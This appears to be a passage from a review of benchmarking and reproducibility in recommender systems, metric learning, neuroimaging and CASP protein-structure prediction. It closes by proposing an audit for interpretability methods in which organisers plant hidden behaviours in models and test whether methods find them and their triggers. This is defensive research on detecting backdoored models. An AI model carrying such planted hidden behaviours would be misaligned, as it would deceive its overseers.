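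Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, extended the audit to 26 papers and could re-run the neural methods from 12. Simpler or older methods outperformed 11 of those 12. The older methods got 50 new tuning trials each, while all but one of the neural methods kept their developers' settings. This was reasonable because the developers had chosen those settings for the same datasets, but it leaves open how the neural methods would have done with 50 new trials of their own.

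The main recommender-systems conference opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reports that the track grew from two papers in its first year to 22 in 2025. It found that documentation and sharing had improved, but that the track's papers still relied on the same few datasets, algorithms and measures. Missing code remains a problem. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) left out two baselines because the official repository contained no code for them. The field has since moved on to recommenders based on diffusion models, and researchers have built another shared evaluation framework, *Eval4DiRec* (2026), to compare them fairly.

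### Metric-learning losses

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for example so that a shop can find products that look like a customer's photograph. Researchers mostly competed by inventing new losses, the formulas that training minimises. One of the oldest, the contrastive loss of 2006, is

ReLU(dₛ − a) + ReLU(b − dₒ)

where dₛ is the distance between two images of the same class, dₒ is the distance between two images of different classes, and a and b are thresholds. The loss is zero once images of the same class are closer than a and images of different classes are further apart than b. Many later papers reported more than twice the accuracy of this loss.

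Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network, output size and image processing. They tuned each method automatically for 50 rounds on images of classes that did not appear in the test, then trained it ten times with its best settings. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

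| Method | Birds | Cars | Online products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive loss, 2006 | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet loss, 2006 | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| Best of 12 methods from 2016–2019 | 67.7% | 85.5% | 76.2% |

The later methods gained three or four percentage points on the cars and products datasets and nothing on the third. Even this comparison favors them, because the last row shows the best of 12 methods, chosen after their scores were known. The gains are still larger than the variation between training runs, so there was some progress, but far less than the papers had reported.

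Much of the apparent improvement came from a few flawed practices. Some researchers tested their own loss with a stronger network than the competing losses had. Most tuned their methods on the test data. Many also copied low scores for the old losses from earlier papers instead of running those losses again. Some of these scores seem to go back to a 2016 implementation that used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32.

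One popular measure would also have failed a null test. On the products dataset, a network with random weights scored 81 out of 100, because the measure gives high scores whenever a dataset has many classes.

The best scores on cars and products came from two losses designed for face recognition. Nothing about these losses is specific to faces, but metric-learning researchers had consistently left them out of their experiments and so missed a real but modest improvement.

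*Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) had also found that the expected ranking disappeared under equal conditions, which makes it less likely that the result depends on Musgrave and colleagues' choices. *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2022) later used the models Musgrave's team had trained to study what the networks had learned, now that accuracy no longer clearly separated the losses.

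### Seventy analyses of one brain-imaging dataset

In both of those fields, researchers could at least agree on whether an answer was right. Brain imaging often lacks that advantage, and its methods of analysis have become steadily more complex and flexible. A typical study reports only one analysis, so readers cannot see how much the result depends on the analyst.

*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) compared how 70 teams analysed the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team had up to 100 days to decide whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. The teams had to correct for the number of places tested, the step missing from the dead salmon analysis, but otherwise they worked as they normally would, and no two used the same procedure.

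84% of the teams reported a positive result on one hypothesis, about 6% on each of three others, and between 21% and 37% on the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%. At least four teams reported a positive result for every hypothesis, so a researcher who wanted one could have found a defensible analysis that produced it.

The organisers ran betting markets on the results. Researchers who had analysed the data expected about 60% of teams to report a positive result on the average hypothesis, but under a third did.

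The teams' underlying maps of brain activity agreed better than their yes-or-no answers did, and pooling the maps revealed clear areas of consensus. Building on this, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) published the results of 24 standard procedures on scans of 1,080 people in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, and other groups have started similar projects with electrical recordings of the brain. But the consensus can still be wrong. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that pooling assumes every procedure is correct, and in the 70-team study, at least four teams had used models that mixed up two effects and produced maps roughly opposite to the majority's.

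This matters for interpretability, where repeated-run checks usually change only the random seed. They don't measure how much results vary when a different person chooses the layer, the dictionary size and the cut-off for calling a feature active.

### Protein structure and the CASP contests

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists have tried for half a century to predict the shape from the sequence. In the early 1990s, researchers reported rapid and often decisive advances. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that the methods then did much worse in practical use, and that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which researchers predicted structures they already knew.

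In 1994 a group led by John Moult started CASP, a contest held every two years to test methods for predicting protein structure. Laboratories that have determined a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence before they publish the structure. Competitors usually have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing who made each prediction.

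Since the third contest, the main score has been

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the experimental one, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. For example, a prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its amino acids within the four distances scores 70. A score near 20 is roughly what a random model gets, about 50 means that the overall shape is right, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

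Predictions in the first contest were poor, and those for the hardest proteins were essentially random. Methods kept changing after that, but overall accuracy hardly improved between about 2002 and 2016. Having a good test did not prevent this, but it made the lack of progress obvious to everyone, which neither the recommendation papers nor the metric-learning papers had done.

Accuracy then rose quickly. In 2018, the best scores on hard proteins went from around 40 to over 60, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 reached a median of 92.4 across all targets. The advance relied on the idea that amino acids that mutate together probably touch each other. Researchers had discussed this idea since the first contest but got poor results for years, until better statistics and then deep learning made it work. So the field benefited from people who kept working on an approach that had long given poor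 results, as Zollman's models would predict.

The 2020 scores were so high that one assessor concluded that the AlphaFold2 team was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues had tried for almost a decade to work out one protein's structure from their own X-ray data, and they solved it readily with AlphaFold2's prediction. Nobody could have looked up the structure beforehand, because it was still unsolved.

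The contests can also show where a new method does not help. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 round, in which 110 groups made predictions for 101 targets. The best predictions for single proteins already matched experiment to within about the experimental error, but deep learning still did no better than traditional methods for RNA.

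CASP had several features that the other fields lacked. Competitors could not tune their methods on the test, because the answers were secret or did not yet exist. They also could not choose a convenient dataset or a weak rival, because everyone faced the same targets. Results from different years were roughly comparable because they used the same scale, which ran from random guesses to experimental accuracy. In brain imaging, researchers shared a dataset without known answers. Recommendation researchers had known answers, but each group chose its own test.

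### Why a shared dataset is not enough

Research on predicting illness from hospital records shows what goes wrong when a field adopts only part of this design. Researchers in the field have had large public datasets for years, and some have built standard prediction tasks from them. But *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) describes an earlier review, which found that only a small fraction of the studies citing those tasks had set-ups similar enough to compare directly. Researchers using the same records had selected different patients or defined the outcome differently.

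Pollet and McDermott therefore re-implemented 12 algorithms from the past decade and ran them on 40 tasks from two hospital datasets. Experts had designed half the tasks. The other half involved predicting whether a randomly chosen event, such as a particular test, would appear in a patient's record within a randomly chosen time.

Newer algorithms did not consistently beat older ones. The best performer used gradient-boosted trees, a technique that combines many small decision trees and was available throughout the decade. It drew up to six million features from the whole record, while an earlier version that used a short list chosen by doctors did much worse. Most of the improvement therefore came from a new way of using an old technique. Similarly, Arora and colleagues closed the gap between neurons and SAE features by changing the procedure.

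The ranking of the 12 algorithms was fairly stable once they all had the same set-up. Between 76% and 92% of the 66 pairs of algorithms kept the same order when the dataset or type of task changed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Rankings from the random tasks agreed well with those from the expert tasks, which suggests that a field can compare methods usefully before it has perfect test questions. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because they come from only two datasets, both from hospitals.

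Interpretability has already had a dispute of this kind, between AxBench and the 2026 reply to it, which both used SAEs from Gemma Scope.

### An audit that interpretability could run

Existing interpretability benchmarks contain some of the necessary parts, but their questions are public and their methods have not had equal tuning. A fuller audit could work like this:

1. Organisers train a few hundred models of several designs and sizes. They plant a hidden behaviour in most of them and give the rest similar training without one. They release some of the models for practice and keep the others secret.
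2. Teams enter old and new methods, including single neurons, probes, SAEs, transcoders, parameter decomposition and natural language autoencoders. The organisers add simple baselines that never look inside the model, such as questioning it.
3. Every method gets the same number of tuning trials, the same computing power and the same labelled examples, and teams may tune only on the practice models.
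4. The organisers release the secret models. For each method, the same AI agent uses the method's output to answer fixed questions by a deadline, such as whether the model has a planted behaviour, what it is, and which prompts trigger it.
5. Assessors score the answers without knowing which method produced them. The old methods enter every later round too, so that scores stay comparable as the models change.

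The fourth step compares neurons, dictionary entries and pieces of weights, which have no common measure, by how well each helps answer the same question. However, the score also depends on how well the agent uses each tool. Having several agents or human teams use each method would show how large that effect is, as the brain-imaging study did for its analysts.

Giving every method equal effort used to be laborious, because someone had to get each old one working properly. Pollet and McDermott gave each of their 12 algorithms to an AI coding agent, with the same template and human review for all. Before using any real data, they checked that each program could find a simple planted signal and used shuffled labels as a control. Interpretability researchers could do the same, with an untrained network as another null test.

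A comparison needs many models to detect a modest improvement. Suppose an old method identifies the planted behaviour in 50% of models and a new one does so in 60%. With 40 models per method, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, larger than the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to five points takes about 200 models per method, though running both methods on the same models should lower that number. CASP gets its targets from laboratories (56 in 2024) that determine structures for their own reasons. Nobody produces models with known hidden behaviours as a by-product on that scale, so someone would have to pay for them.

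### Where the analogy breaks down

Biologists can determine a protein's structure by experiment, independently of any prediction, but researchers have no comparable way to determine the true explanation of a large network. Organisers who plant a behaviour know what they trained the model to do, but not how the network does it. An audit that uses planted behaviours would therefore test whether methods find the causes of behaviour, but would be a much weaker test of whether they describe the mechanism correctly.

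Analysts can disagree even when the data have a known answer. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* describes a challenge with simulated brain scans in which different analysis choices led to different results. Simulated data do make it possible to tell which results are wrong. But a good score on simulated scans may not carry over to real brains, and the same caution applies to testing interpretability methods on planted behaviours.

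Interventions can partly replace the missing experiment. Teams could submit predictions of how changing a particular activation or weight will affect a model, and the organisers could then make the change and record the result. This would work for models of any size, and nobody could look up the answers in advance. But several different explanations could predict all the tested changes correctly, as Méloux and colleagues' results on tiny networks suggest.

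A method can also win a prediction contest without providing understanding. AlphaFold2 won CASP with a large neural network, and Lupas and colleagues dismiss as semantics the objection that a solution should include understanding. Biologists can accept that because they wanted the structures. A network that nobody understands could likewise win an interpretability contest by perfectly predicting the effects of interventions, but interpretability researchers could hardly call that a success.
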